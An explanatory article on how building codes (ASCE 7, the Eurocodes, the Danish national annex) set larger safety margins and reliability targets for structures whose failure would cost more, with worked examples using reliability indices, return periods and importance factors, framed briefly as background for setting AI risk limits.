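# Larger safety margins for worse failures: importance factors, reliability classes and limits on AI risk

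## What is a design margin, and how can it grow with the consequences of failure?

A design margin is the gap between the load engineers expect a structure to carry and the load at which it would fail. Building codes always require some margin, because nobody knows in advance exactly how strong a beam will be or how hard the wind will blow on it. Many codes also require a larger margin where a failure would do more harm. They group structures with similar consequences of failure into consequence classes. Barns and greenhouses are near the bottom, houses and offices are in the middle, and hospitals and concert halls are near the top. Structures in higher classes have to meet stricter numerical requirements.

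Structural engineers have worked for decades with answers to how much more margin a worse failure deserves, and why. The companies and governments that set AI risk limits (levels of estimated risk or of dangerous capability beyond which a developer must stop or add safeguards) face a similar question, since the harms they worry about differ enormously in size. Engineers treat safety as a matter of probability and have their own terms for describing it.

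### Load, resistance and failure

A load is anything that pushes or pulls on a structure, such as its own weight, a crowd, snow, wind or earthquake shaking. Resistance is the structure's capacity to withstand loads. Both are uncertain, because two bars from the same steel mill break at slightly different forces and nobody knows how strong the worst storm of the next fifty years will be. Engineers therefore treat the resistance R and the effect of the loads E as random variables and calculate g = R − E. The structure survives while g is positive and fails when g is zero or below. BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural design* (2002) uses this scheme. It is the British edition of EN 1990, the standard that sets the safety rules for the other European structural codes. "Failure" here usually means collapse or something close to it. Sagging floors and annoying vibrations have separate, looser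 limits.

Köhler (2025), in *Structural Safety Criteria*, works through a simple case, a single bar under a single load. Each square millimetre of the bar's cross-section can carry 1 kilonewton on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The load also averages 1 kilonewton, with a standard deviation of 0.34, and both are normally distributed. A bar with a cross-section of one square millimetre would fail half the time. To reduce the failure probability to about 7 in 100,000, the bar needs a cross-section of about 2.6 square millimetres, which makes its average strength about 2.6 times the average load.

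With the same figures, a bar of about 2.9 square millimetres has a failure probability of less than 1 in 100,000, so 11 per cent more steel makes failure roughly eight times less likely. The extra steel needed for a stricter target depends on the tails of the distributions, though, and very high loads are more common in reality than a normal distribution implies. (According to BSI's text, extreme-value distributions would suit variable loads better.) If the load follows a Gumbel distribution, a common choice for yearly maxima, the bar has to be thicker to begin with, and the same eightfold improvement takes about 18 per cent more steel.

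### The reliability index

For Köhler's bar, g averages about 1.63 kilonewtons and has a standard deviation of about 0.43. Failure, at g = 0, therefore lies 3.8 standard deviations below the average. That number is the reliability index, written β. It converts into a failure probability through

P = Φ(−β),

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, so that Φ(−β) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity lands at least β standard deviations below its mean. When g is not normally distributed the geometric picture no longer holds exactly, and β becomes just another way of writing P. A higher β means a safer structure.

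| Reliability index β | Failure probability P | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 2,100 |
| 3.8 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 14,000 |
| 4.3 | 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 117,000 |

A small increase in β makes failure much less likely, with each half-point step in the table dividing the probability by seven or eight. *Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014) gives the rough approximation P ≈ 10^(−β) for β between 1 and 4. It is accurate to within a factor of about three.

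Each of these probabilities is meaningful only with a reference period, the length of time it covers, which is usually 1 year or 50 years. If each year's worst load is independent of every other year's, the chance of surviving 50 years is the one-year chance raised to the 50th power, or Φ(β₅₀) = Φ(β₁)⁵⁰. An index of 4.7 for one year then corresponds to about 3.8 for 50 years. Both indices describe the same structure, but a reader who ignored the reference periods would think they described two buildings, one more than fifty times safer than the other.

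The mistake is easy to make because the literature uses both one-year and 50-year periods, sometimes in one sentence. *Target Reliability*, part of a model code from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), recommends indices for a one-year period. An article in STRUCTURE magazine (2022) on the American load standard, ASCE 7, pairs an index of 3.0 with an annual failure probability of 3 × 10⁻⁵. By the formula, an index of 3.0 corresponds to a probability of 1.3 × 10⁻³, over forty times the article's figure. The two figures agree only if the index covers 50 years and the probability covers one.

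The calculation excludes gross errors, meaning human mistakes in design, construction or use, such as a misread drawing or a missing row of bolts. BSI therefore warns that β does not necessarily indicate how often structures really fail, and describes the calculated probabilities as notional values for setting code factors and comparing structures. Designs that satisfy the same code can also differ in β. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, calculated values from 2.9 to 6.8 for structural members designed under different countries' choices within the Eurocodes. It adds that a whole structure is normally more reliable than any one of its members.

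### Characteristic values and partial factors

Hardly any designers calculate β for a beam. Code writers do the probabilistic work beforehand and give designers a simpler check, which replaces each distribution with a single number called the characteristic value. For the strength of a material, the Eurocodes normally use a value that only 5 per cent of specimens would fall below. For snow, wind and other climatic loads, they use the value that has a 2 per cent chance of being exceeded in any one year.

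The designer then divides the characteristic strength by one partial factor, multiplies the characteristic load by another, and checks that the lowered strength still exceeds the raised load. The partial factors allow for uncertainty that the characteristic values don't cover, and a chosen β determines how large they must be. Vrouwenvelder describes a fairly simple way to derive them, which sets the load used in the check some number of standard deviations above its mean and the strength some number below, both in proportion to β. BSI gives the usual numbers as 0.7β for the load and 0.8β for the strength. The multipliers are less than 1 because an extreme load and an unusually weak bar are unlikely to coincide.

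For Köhler's bar and a target of 3.8, this puts the load at 1.90 kilonewtons and the strength at 0.70 kilonewtons per square millimetre. The 5 per cent strength is 0.84, so the partial factor on strength is 1.20. Vrouwenvelder usually takes the mean as the characteristic load, and on that convention the partial factor on the load is 1.90. A designer who knew nothing about probability could apply the two factors and arrive at a bar of about 2.7 square millimetres, slightly thicker than the exact answer. (The code writers did not derive most of the Eurocode factors this way. They chiefly relied on calibration, which means choosing factors so that new designs match the reliability of older ones that people already accepted.)

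### Return periods

Engineers often describe a rare load by its return period, the average time between events at least that large. A load with a 2 per cent yearly chance has a return period of 50 years, and the chance of at least one such load in 50 years is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. A structure that could only just carry this load would not be safe enough, so the partial factor has to provide much of the safety margin.

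*Lost in Load Factors?* (Zhou and Fong, 2026) explains that a 700-year wind has a 1-in-700 chance of being exceeded in any year, and about a 7 per cent chance over a 50-year building life. It does not arrive once every 700 years, as the term "return period" leads people to think. Earthquake engineers tend to fix the chance over 50 years first, and a 10 per cent chance corresponds to a return period of 475 years.

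A building can survive a load above the design value because the calculation of its strength includes a separate margin. So the chance of failure is far smaller than the 7 per cent chance of a wind stronger than the one in the calculation.

### Three ways to require more of a higher class

The reliability index β measures only the probability of failure, without accounting for its consequences. A column in a barn and a column in a hospital with the same β are equally likely to fail, even though the failure in the hospital could harm more people. *A Severity-Aware Reliability Index for Risk-Informed Structural Design* (2025) treats this as a defect and proposes an index that accounts for the average consequence of failure. Existing codes keep β as a measure of probability and account for consequences by setting different requirements for different classes of structure.

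One method is to multiply the design load by an importance factor, a number that depends on the consequence class. Older editions of ASCE 7 used this method for wind loads, with a factor of 1.15 for buildings one class above ordinary.

Another way to increase the margin is to make the designer plan for a rarer event. Newer editions of ASCE 7 replace the importance factor for wind with a separate wind map for each class. The class that used to have a factor of 1.15 must now be designed for a 1,700-year wind, compared with a 700-year wind for ordinary buildings. Regulators can set stricter requirements for unusual facilities. ASCE mentions liquefied natural gas plants that must withstand a 10,000-year wind.

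Code writers can also set a lower failure probability for the higher class and calculate the loads or factors from it. The Eurocode's target reliability index for 50 years, for example, rises from 3.8 to 4.3 where the consequences of failure are high. The 2022 edition of ASCE 7 used this method for snow. According to STRUCTURE magazine's *What Has Changed and Why?*, its developers used records from nearly 8,000 places to calculate the loads for each class directly from that class's target reliability, so they no longer needed a snow importance factor.

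These are three expressions of one idea, and the wind rules make it easy to check. Zhou and Fong quote a relation, fitted to records from outside the hurricane regions, between the return period T in years and the total factor F by which a designer must multiply the pressure of a 50-year wind:

√F = 0.36 + 0.1 ln(12T).

F is 1.60 for a 700-year wind, the same as the ordinary load factor under the old rules. For a 1,700-year wind it is 1.83, almost the same as the 1.84 that the old rules got by multiplying 1.6 by the importance factor of 1.15. Replacing the multiplier with a rarer wind therefore barely changed the required strength. Example earthquake values from ISO, the international standards body, show a similar equivalence. A load coefficient of 0.4 from a 500-year event with a factor of 1.0 gives the same design load as a coefficient of 0.2 from a 100-year event with a factor of 2.0.

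For earthquakes there is a formula that connects all three. The drafters of the European seismic standard, *EN 1998-1* (2004), start from the observation that the yearly chance of exceeding a given ground acceleration falls off roughly as that acceleration raised to the power −k, with k generally around 3. To reduce the chance of exceeding the design earthquake from P₀ to P₁, a designer must then multiply the design load by approximately

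γ = (P₁/P₀)^(−1/k).

If code writers want to halve the chance of exceedance for a class of buildings, from 10 per cent in 50 years to 5 per cent, the importance factor is the cube root of 2, or 1.26, and the return period goes from 475 years to 975. If the building's strength also rises by 26 per cent and its relative scatter stays the same, its failure probability halves as well. For the bar, raising the target β from 3.8 to 4.3 required 11 per cent more steel, and multiplying the load by 1.11 would have had the same effect. The Eurocode suggests a multiplier of about that size for its top class.

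However, the conversion depends on the site. If k is 1.5 instead of 3, halving the chance takes a factor of 1.59, and a factor of 1.26 only reduces it from 10 per cent to about 7. STRUCTURE magazine reports that the ratio between snow loads for different classes also varies with the local climate. A code that uses the same multiplier everywhere therefore gives hospitals in different regions different amounts of extra safety. To fix the probability instead, the code has to let the multiplier vary.

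Whichever form the code writers choose, they still have to decide how large the step between classes should be. BSI says the required reliability should take into account how the structure might fail, the possible loss of life, injury and money, public aversion to failure, and the expense of reducing the risk, but it doesn't say how to weight these factors. If one building's collapse would kill a hundred times as many people as another's, keeping the expected number of deaths equal would require a failure probability a hundred times lower. Raising the reliability index from 3.8 to 4.3 lowers the probability by a factor of eight. Public aversion to large disasters is a reason to lower it more than a hundredfold, and the cost of the extra strength is a reason to lower it less.

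## How does ASCE 7 ask more of hospitals and other essential buildings?

Under ASCE 7, engineers design a hospital for about 24 per cent more wind pressure than an office block on the same site, and for 50 per cent more earthquake force. For snow, the difference varies from town to town. The increases differ because the loads have different statistics and buildings respond to them differently.

### The four risk categories

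Category I is for buildings whose collapse would endanger few people, such as barns and sheds. Category II covers most homes, offices, shops and factories. Category III is for buildings whose failure would be a substantial hazard to human life, including almost any building with more than 5,000 occupants. Category IV is for essential facilities, which have to keep working through a disaster. These include hospitals, and the City of Tampa's *Risk Category Designations* also lists air traffic control towers and the tanks and pumps that supply water for fighting fires.

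Engineers don't usually take a building's category from ASCE 7. According to Modern Steel Construction's *The Performance Basis for ASCE 7-10* (2010), the 2010 edition dropped its list of building types. It also changed the term "occupancy category" to "risk category", because the acceptable risk depends on more than a building's use. A water treatment plant that serves thousands of people and has no backup belongs in a higher category than one of several plants that can back each other up.

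The detailed list is in the International Building Code (IBC), a model code that American states and cities adopt, often with changes. Showalter and Hyde (2024), in *2024 IBC Significant Structural Changes Risk Categories (IBC Chapter 16)*, explain that the IBC's table overrides the one in ASCE 7. They quote the standard's commentary that acceptable risk is "an issue of public policy rather than purely a technical one". A city can therefore alter the list when it adopts the code, and an owner can choose a higher category than the law requires.

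The 2024 IBC moved many buildings into higher risk categories. Previously, a hospital was in category IV only if it offered emergency surgery or emergency treatment, and a nursing home with fewer than 50 patients was below category III. Now nearly all facilities that give round-the-clock medical care to more than five people are in category IV, and so are most jails. Patients under anaesthetic and prisoners can't get out on their own, and nobody can quickly move them to another suitable building. The importance factors haven't changed, but the reclassification raises the earthquake design force for a new 40-patient nursing home by half.

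The 2024 code, by contrast, lowered the category of some large parking garages, and almost all garages are now in category II. The code assumes one occupant for every 200 square feet, so a garage of more than a million square feet could count as having over 5,000 occupants and end up in category III. The change was made because that many people are unlikely to be in a garage when a natural disaster strikes.

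A building with several uses takes the category of its most critical use. If its parts are structurally separate, each can have its own category, but a part that contains the exit route or emergency power for a higher-category part must take that part's category. Solar panels are in category IV if they and their batteries are the dedicated, stand-alone backup power for a category IV building.

### Wind

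The 2010 edition of ASCE 7 introduced wind maps with return periods of 300 years for category I, 700 for category II and 1,700 for categories III and IV together. The 2016 edition gave category IV its own 3,000-year map. The relation that Zhou and Fong quote, √F = 0.36 + 0.1 ln(12T), converts these periods into loads. For T = 3,000, the logarithm of 36,000 is 10.49, so √F is 1.409 and F is 1.99, which is 1.24 times the 1.60 for an ordinary building.

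| Risk category | Return period (years) | Chance of a stronger wind in 50 years | Factor F on a 50-year wind pressure | Load relative to category II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 300 | 15% | 1.39 | 0.87 |
| II | 700 | 7% | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| III | 1,700 | 2.9% | 1.83 | 1.15 |
| IV | 3,000 | 1.7% | 1.99 | 1.24 |

Wind speed grows with the logarithm of the return period, so designing for a wind more than four times rarer raises the load by only 24 per cent. This formula applies away from hurricane coasts. On those coasts, the maps use other data and the ratios can differ. In Mayfield, Kentucky, the mapped wind speeds for categories III and IV are 113 and 118 miles per hour. Pressure grows with the square of speed, so the category IV load there is 9 per cent higher, which matches the formula.

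McAllister, Wang and Ellingwood (2018), in *Risk-Informed Mean Recurrence Intervals for Updated Wind Maps in ASCE 7-16*, tested whether the return periods meet ASCE 7's reliability targets. They confirmed the three existing periods, calculated the new one for category IV, and found that all four meet the targets for winds other than hurricanes. Analyses from the early 1980s had suggested that structures were less reliable against wind than against gravity loads such as furniture and people. McAllister and colleagues used newer wind-tunnel data on directionality to account for how rarely the strongest wind blows from the direction in which a building is most vulnerable. With those data, they found that reliability against wind was higher than the earlier analyses had suggested and comparable to reliability against gravity loads.

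For wind loads, the insurer FM applies an importance factor of 1.15 and a safety factor of 2.0 to every building it covers, whatever its risk category. Zhou and Fong calculate that this corresponds to a return period of about 8,800 years. The requirement covers only roofs, cladding and their fastenings, and FM's purpose is to reduce property losses.

### Earthquakes

For earthquake loads, ASCE 7-22 still uses an importance factor of 1.0 for risk categories I and II, 1.25 for category III and 1.5 for category IV. This factor works differently from one on wind or snow loads because engineers expect most buildings to suffer damage in a severe earthquake. Steel absorbs energy when it bends permanently, so a building that can bend far without breaking does not need to resist the full force of the shaking.

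ASCE 7 allows for this with the response modification coefficient, R. The designer works out the force the building would feel if it stayed perfectly elastic and divides it by R, which is larger for structural systems that can deform further. The importance factor I reduces R. For a fairly stiff building, the horizontal design force is

V = S × W / (R/I),

where W is the building's weight and S is its acceleration in the design earthquake, as a fraction of gravity, if it never yielded.

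The Veterans Administration's mental health and research building in Seattle, which opened in 2019, is a six-storey category IV structure with steel braces of a type for which R is 8. On a site where S is 1, an ordinary building with these braces needs a design strength of 12.5 per cent of its weight. In category III, R/I falls to 6.4 and the required strength rises to 15.6 per cent, and in category IV, R/I is 5.3 and the required strength is 18.8 per cent. The category IV building is 50 per cent stronger than the ordinary one, so the same earthquake pushes it less far past the point where it starts to yield and does less damage.

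ASCE takes most of its earthquake rules from provisions published by the Federal Emergency Management Agency. *NEHRP Recommended Seismic Provisions for New Buildings and Other Structures* (2020) describes the intended result of these rules in terms of the maximum considered earthquake, which is very rare, intense shaking. At most sites, it is slightly weaker than the level with a 2 per cent chance of being exceeded in 50 years. The design earthquake is two-thirds as strong as the maximum considered earthquake.

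| Risk category | Importance factor | Tolerated chance of collapse in the maximum considered earthquake | Tolerated chance of failure of an ordinary member in the same earthquake | Usual limit on sideways movement between floors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | 1.0 | 10% | 25% | 2% of storey height |
| III | 1.25 | 5% | 15% | 1.5% |
| IV | 1.5 | 2.5% | 9% | 1% |

(An "ordinary" member here is one whose failure could injure a few people without bringing the building down. Most category I structures follow the rules for category II, and some are exempt from earthquake design altogether. Older articles, including Modern Steel Construction's, give collapse chances of 6 and 3 per cent for categories III and IV.)

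The importance factors and the tolerated probabilities fit together closely. When ASCE 7 sets the maximum considered earthquake, it treats the shaking that would bring a building down as lognormally distributed, with a logarithmic standard deviation of 0.6. A 10 per cent chance of collapse then puts the earthquake 1.28 standard deviations below the median shaking needed for collapse. If a building with 1.5 times the strength can withstand 1.5 times the shaking, the gap widens by ln(1.5)/0.6, or 0.68, and the chance of collapse becomes

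Φ(−1.28 − 0.68) = Φ(−1.96) = 2.5 per cent.

A factor of 1.25 gives 4.9 per cent. If the starting figure is 25 per cent, as for ordinary members, the same two factors give 14.8 and 8.9 per cent. The least certain assumption is that resistance to collapse grows in proportion to strength, since a stronger frame can't necessarily deform further before it falls.

These figures are for one particular earthquake. The target for category II is a 1 per cent chance of collapse over 50 years, counting weaker and stronger earthquakes too. FEMA says only that the chance is lower for the higher categories. Using the power law from the European seismic standard with k = 3, the chance would be about 0.5 per cent for a building 1.25 times as strong and about 0.3 per cent for one 1.5 times as strong. Near some major faults, where the probabilistic calculation gives extremely strong shaking, the code writers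 cap the maximum considered earthquake, so both hospitals and houses there have a higher chance of collapse than the target.

Strength alone would not keep a hospital open, because a sound building with jammed doors and burst pipes is of little use to a surgeon. The stricter limits on movement between floors protect partitions, pipes and other parts that span from one floor to the next. In a storey 4 metres high, an ordinary building may move 8 centimetres and a hospital 4. (Low buildings with suitably flexible walls and ceilings get slightly looser limits.)

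Equipment has a separate importance factor. It is 1.5 for components that matter to life safety in any building, such as sprinklers and escape stairs, and for those that a category IV building needs to keep operating. These components need stronger anchorage, and for important equipment someone also has to show through testing, past experience or analysis that it would still work after the design earthquake. Showalter and Hyde point out that the requirements for equipment and other non-structural systems are identical in categories II and III, so a category III building is stronger but offers little more assurance that it could reopen soon after an earthquake.

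FEMA aims for category IV buildings to be safe to occupy after the design earthquake, with working exits and functioning essential equipment. The owner, the local code or the authorities decide which functions are essential. FEMA doesn't specify a probability of success, because engineers can't yet predict this kind of performance well enough. It cites 2018 analyses in which the chance of inspectors declaring a building unsafe varied with the structural system, in some cases to a potentially unacceptable degree.

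Location can matter more than any of this. Engineers assign each building a seismic design category based on the local shaking and the building's risk category. The design category governs the construction details and the permitted structural systems. Category A, the lowest, has no earthquake requirements, even for hospitals. The estimates of local shaking also change between editions. In Savannah, Georgia, ordinary buildings on soft soil dropped from category D to the less demanding C when ASCE 7-22 introduced new design spectra, which give lower accelerations for such sites, according to S. K. Ghosh Associates' *Understanding the Multi-Period Soil-Modified Design Response Spectra of ASCE 7-22*.

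### Snow, ice, floods and tornadoes

Before 2022, designers multiplied the snow load by 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 for categories I to IV. The factors for ice thickness on structures were 0.8, 1.0, 1.15 and 1.25. ASCE 7-22 instead has separate maps for each category, though some reprints of its table of importance factors still show the deleted columns.

An importance factor doesn't correct a bad estimate of the underlying load. The old snow rules combined a 50-year load with a load factor of 1.6, which their developers had derived from average behaviour at eight locations. That average fit Baltimore badly. The city's 50-year ground snow load was 25 pounds per square foot, or 40 after applying the 1.6. STRUCTURE magazine puts the new figure for an ordinary building at 60, because Baltimore usually gets little snow but can get an enormous amount in a short time. A hospital designed under the old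 national rule, with its importance factor of 1.2, would have been built for 48 pounds, less than the standard now requires for an office. Baltimore County, however, had already set a stricter minimum.

The correction added little cost. Roof loads rose by 5 per cent on average across the country, and they may fall in Minneapolis, where heavy snow is routine and extremes are closer to the typical year. In the magazine's analysis of two metal buildings in Baltimore, the new snow loads added about 1 per cent to the total cost.

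Flood rules came later, in the second supplement to ASCE 7-22. According to ENR's *ASCE Adds 500-Year Flood Protection to 7-22 Design Standard*, category I structures still use the 100-year floodplain to determine flood loads, while all others must use the 500-year floodplain. Over 50 years, the chance of a flood exceeding the 100-year level is 39 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the 500-year level. The supplement appeared too late for the 2024 IBC, and STRUCTURE's *FAQ on SEI Standards* describes it as a proposal for the 2027 edition.

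Tornado loads, new in ASCE 7-22, apply only to categories III and IV, with return periods of 1,700 and 3,000 years respectively. STRUCTURE's *Are Target Performance Objectives Consistent with Recent Damage Observations?* mentions press reports that the standard's committee left out category II because the building industry objected to the cost. It also cites a committee member who said that those reports contained misquotations and that a study had found the weaker tornadoes covered by the rules would govern the design only of category III and IV structures.

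Even there, the new loads often make no difference, because a tornado is so unlikely to hit any single site. For a large building in Mayfield, the 1,700-year tornado wind is 82 miles per hour, well below the 113 for ordinary wind. In calculations of the uplift on the roof edge there, ordinary wind still determined the design for a category III building, but for category IV the tornado uplift was 24 per cent larger than the uplift from other winds. A tornado as strong as the one that struck Mayfield in December 2021 has a return period of about 100,000 years at a given site, so the rules don't attempt to cover it.

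### The target failure probabilities

Since 2010, ASCE 7 has included the target failure probabilities behind its rules. Engineers can use them to justify an unusual design by showing that it is at least as reliable as one that follows the ordinary rules. Except for earthquakes and a few extraordinary events, the targets apply to a single member or connection and depend on both the risk category and how that part would fail. Each entry below gives the 50-year reliability index β, followed by the maximum annual failure probability.

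| How the member fails | I | II | III | IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually, without damage spreading widely | 2.5; 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0; 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.25; 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5; 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Suddenly, or with damage spreading widely | 3.0; 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5; 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.75; 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.0; 7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Suddenly, and with damage spreading widely | 3.5; 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.0; 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.25; 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.5; 1 × 10⁻⁷ |

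(Modern Steel Construction's version of this table has 5 × 10⁻⁵ where categories II and IV should have 5 × 10⁻⁶. That would make a beam in a hospital likelier to fail than one in an office. An index of 3.5 over 50 years works out at about 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year.)

How a member fails affects the tolerated probability of failure more than the type of building does. For a member that fails gradually, the tolerated probability is six times lower in a hospital than in an office. Within the office, it is over forty times lower for a member that would snap without warning and bring down its neighbours than for one that would sag first. A steel beam that bends visibly gives people time to leave and lets other beams take over some of its load.

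The maps set higher loads for buildings in higher risk categories, while the rules for each material reduce the strength that a designer may count on, depending on how a member would fail. American steel designers, for example, may use 90 per cent of a member's calculated strength if it would fail by yielding, but only 75 per cent if it would fracture.

*A Severity-Aware Reliability Index for Risk-Informed Structural Design* argues that a higher risk category makes failure rarer "but not necessarily less damaging", and that ASCE 7 gives engineers no way to assess whether a failure would be local or widespread. The objection is fair for wind and snow, where the higher category only adds strength. A hospital roof designed for more snow may collapse just as completely once the snow is heavy enough. The objection is weaker for earthquakes, because the importance factor and the movement limits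 also reduce the damage in a given earthquake. The table of targets distinguishes only coarsely between kinds of failure, since the loss of one floor and the loss of a whole tower could fall in the same row. The paper proposes keeping the ASCE 7 targets for how often a structure may fail and adding a separate limit on severity, which would be stricter for critical infrastructure.

The earthquake targets are much looser than those for other loads. A 1 per cent chance of collapse in 50 years is about 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, nearly seven times the tolerated probability that a single beam in the same building fails gradually under other loads. Even at 0.3 per cent in 50 years, a hospital would be about twelve times as likely to collapse as one of its beams would be to fail gradually. FEMA attributes the difference largely to the cost of earthquake protection and believes real collapse rates are lower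 than the calculated ones.

### Proposals for the next edition

ASCE is preparing the next edition, ASCE 7-28, and scheduled a meeting of its main committee for 18 November 2026. FEMA's provisions normally feed into ASCE 7 and then into the IBC. A body within the National Institute of Building Sciences (NIBS) develops those provisions and has been working on a 2026 version. According to NIBS, one of the body's teams planned to review whether the limits on how far floors can shift relative to each other match the reliability targets.

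A larger change would be to design for how soon a building can reopen after an earthquake. NIBS is developing criteria for this "functional recovery". The criteria may not fit the existing risk categories, which mostly reflect danger to life. In ENR's *Report to Congress Calls for Framework to Cut Post-Quake Recovery Time*, Ronald Hamburger, the engineer who wrote the Modern Steel Construction article, gives the example of a grocery store. Its collapse might be only a moderate danger to life, but a town may need it open within days.

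Another proposed chapter covers loads under future conditions. NCSEA's *Do the ASCE 7 Wind Speed Maps Include the Effects of Climate Change?* explains that most structures last 50 to 100 years, during which hurricanes are likely to become more intense. A hospital designed today for a 3,000-year wind might then face that wind more often than once every 3,000 years on average. The chapter would guide designers and owners who want to allow for this.

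## How do the Eurocodes turn consequence classes into factors?

ASCE 7 raises the design loads on a hospital by different amounts for wind, snow and earthquakes. The Eurocodes apply a single multiplier to nearly all of a building's loads. It raises the loads from snow, wind, crowds and the building's own weight by 10 per cent for a concert hall, and lowers them by 10 per cent for a barn. Earthquakes have a separate set of factors. All of these values are defaults, which each country can replace in a supplement called a national annex.

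### From consequence class to load factor

EN 1990:2002 has three consequence classes. CC3 includes grandstands and concert halls, CC2 includes homes and offices, and CC1 includes greenhouses and farm buildings that people seldom enter. Each consequence class has a matching reliability class, RC1 to RC3, with a minimum reliability index β and a multiplier, K_FI. The designer applies K_FI to the ordinary partial factors on loads, which are 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.5 for variable ones.

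| Class | Minimum β, 50 years | Minimum β, 1 year | K_FI | Factor on permanent loads | Factor on variable loads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC1, RC1 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 0.9 | 1.215 | 1.35 |
| CC2, RC2 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 1.35 | 1.5 |
| CC3, RC3 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 1.1 | 1.485 | 1.65 |

K_FI applies only to unfavourable loads, those that push the structure towards failure. The weight of a roof helps stop the wind from lifting it off, so increasing that weight by 10 per cent in the calculation would make the uplift check easier to pass.

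The whole chain is in an "informative" annex, which countries are free to ignore. Calgaro and Gulvanessian, who both helped to draft EN 1990, describe it in *Management of reliability and risk in the Eurocode System* as a set of tools for national authorities. In their view, choosing a β directly is still work for specialists, whereas any designer can use K_FI. A country could give a structure a reliability class that differs from its consequence class, but the two are the same in almost every national annex, according to *Annual reliability requirements for bridges and viaducts* (de Vries, Steenbergen and Maljaars, 2023).

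EN 1990 defines the classes in words, such as a "medium" consequence for loss of human life, and doesn't give numbers of deaths. In 1978 the European concrete committee CEB had proposed a numerical table of failure probabilities, based on the economic damage and on how many people a failure would endanger. Over 50 years, the tolerated probability ranged from 1 in 1,000, for minor damage and fewer than 0.1 people in danger on average, to 1 in 10 million, for major damage and more than ten people. That is a factor of 10,000, compared with a factor of 57 between RC1 and RC3. Calgaro and Gulvanessian report that the committee left the table out of its 1990 model code because it seemed too sensitive.

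The two columns of β in EN 1990 are equivalent only if failures in different years are independent. De Vries and colleagues point out that this is unrealistic, because a bridge has the same strength and weight every year. A bridge that is too weak will probably fail early, so one that has stood for decades is probably strong. They modelled a concrete bridge whose own weight made up 70 per cent of the load, assuming no deterioration or traffic growth. If the bridge just met a β of 4.3 over 100 years, its lowest one-year β was 4.9, in the early years. Independence would have given about 5.2. The bridge was more than five times as likely to fail in its worst year as dividing its 100-year failure probability by 100 would suggest.

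Many national annexes require the 100-year period for bridges in RC3, which makes the target stricter than the default of 4.3 over 50 years. The targets for old bridges are much looser because strengthening an existing bridge is expensive. The Dutch road authority requires 4.3 over 100 years for new bridges and 3.3 over 30 years for those built before 2012. For the same concrete bridge, the lowest one-year indices under these two requirements are 4.9 and 3.7. The failure probabilities differ more than two hundredfold, compared with about eightfold between one consequence class and the next.

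### What 10 per cent more load achieves

Köhler's bar can show whether the multipliers produce the reliability that the classes call for. Its strength and load both average 1, with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.34, so a cross-section of a square millimetres gives a reliability index of

β = (a − 1) / √(0.01a² + 0.1156).

Solving for a gives the area each target requires. Multiplying the middle class's area of 2.63 square millimetres by K_FI gives another area, and putting that back into the formula gives the index it achieves.

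| Class | Target β | Area required (mm²) | Area using K_FI (mm²) | β using K_FI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC1 | 3.3 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 3.31 |
| RC2 | 3.8 | 2.63 | 2.63 | 3.80 |
| RC3 | 4.3 | 2.93 | 2.90 | 4.25 |

(Köhler's slide has 2.615 for the middle area, which corresponds to an index of about 3.77.)

Each class needs about 11 per cent more material than the one below, and a multiplier of 1.1 comes close to this.

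But the match depends on the load. If the load follows a Gumbel distribution, the same multipliers give indices of about 3.5, 3.8 and 4.1, and the top class is only about three times less likely to fail than the middle one. For a steadier load, more like the building's own weight, with a standard deviation of 0.10, a multiplier of 1.1 raises the index from 3.8 to 4.34, slightly more than required. So a single multiplier for all loads gives a concert hall with heavy concrete floors more extra safety than one with a light roof in a snowy region. ASCE 7 avoids some of this by treating each kind of load separately.

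The step between classes is also small compared with the variation within a class, so some beams in offices will be more reliable than some beams in concert halls. JRC's range of 2.9 to 6.8 for members designed under different countries' rules is nearly eight times as wide as the half-point step. Calgaro and Gulvanessian write that a design with the recommended factors should generally exceed 3.8, though some structures will fall short, and that many engineers treat 3.8 as a target for the code as a whole. JRC's *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (2024), quoted in Formichi's *EN 1990 ‘Eurocode’* (2025), concludes that designs with load factors of 1.35 and 1.5 meet 3.8 on average, which is a weaker guarantee than a minimum of 3.8.

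### Stricter checking for higher classes

Calgaro and Gulvanessian note that actual failure rates depend mainly on human error, and adding steel is a poor way to guard against mistakes such as a misread drawing. EN 1990's annex therefore also links each reliability class to a level of design supervision, which determines who checks the calculations and drawings, and to a level of inspection during construction. Countries can also set requirements for the competence and experience of designers and checkers.

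Calgaro and Gulvanessian use bridges as their example. Engineers supervise bridge design more closely than building design, and inspect the materials and construction more carefully. Calgaro and Gulvanessian sketch a distribution of β for bridges that lies above the one for buildings, and attribute the gap to this extra control. The sketch is symbolic, and they give no measurements to support it.

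The same annex also allows a designer to use a lower partial factor on strength if inspection is stricter than the class requires. The reasoning is that better inspection makes the actual strength less uncertain, so the design needs a smaller margin. In a country that accepts this reduction, a more closely inspected structure can contain less steel.

### How Denmark departs from the defaults

Denmark made the optional annex compulsory and changed much of it. Danish Standards' *National Annex to Eurocode 0* (2021) has lower reliability indices than EN 1990 in every class.

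| Class | Default β, 1 year | Danish β, 1 year | Tolerated failure probability relative to the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| RC1 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 5 times |
| RC2 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 7 times |
| RC3 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 13 times |

The Danish index for RC2, the class that includes offices, is 3.3 over 50 years, the same as the default for a barn. Danish offices aren't necessarily as likely to collapse as barns elsewhere, because a calculated index depends heavily on the distributions assumed. The Danish annex specifies the distributions behind its indices and uses a Gumbel distribution for variable loads. Köhler's bar of 2.63 square millimetres has an index of 3.8 if the load is normally distributed and about 2.9 if it follows a Gumbel distribution, which is a larger difference than the one between the Danish and default targets for RC2.

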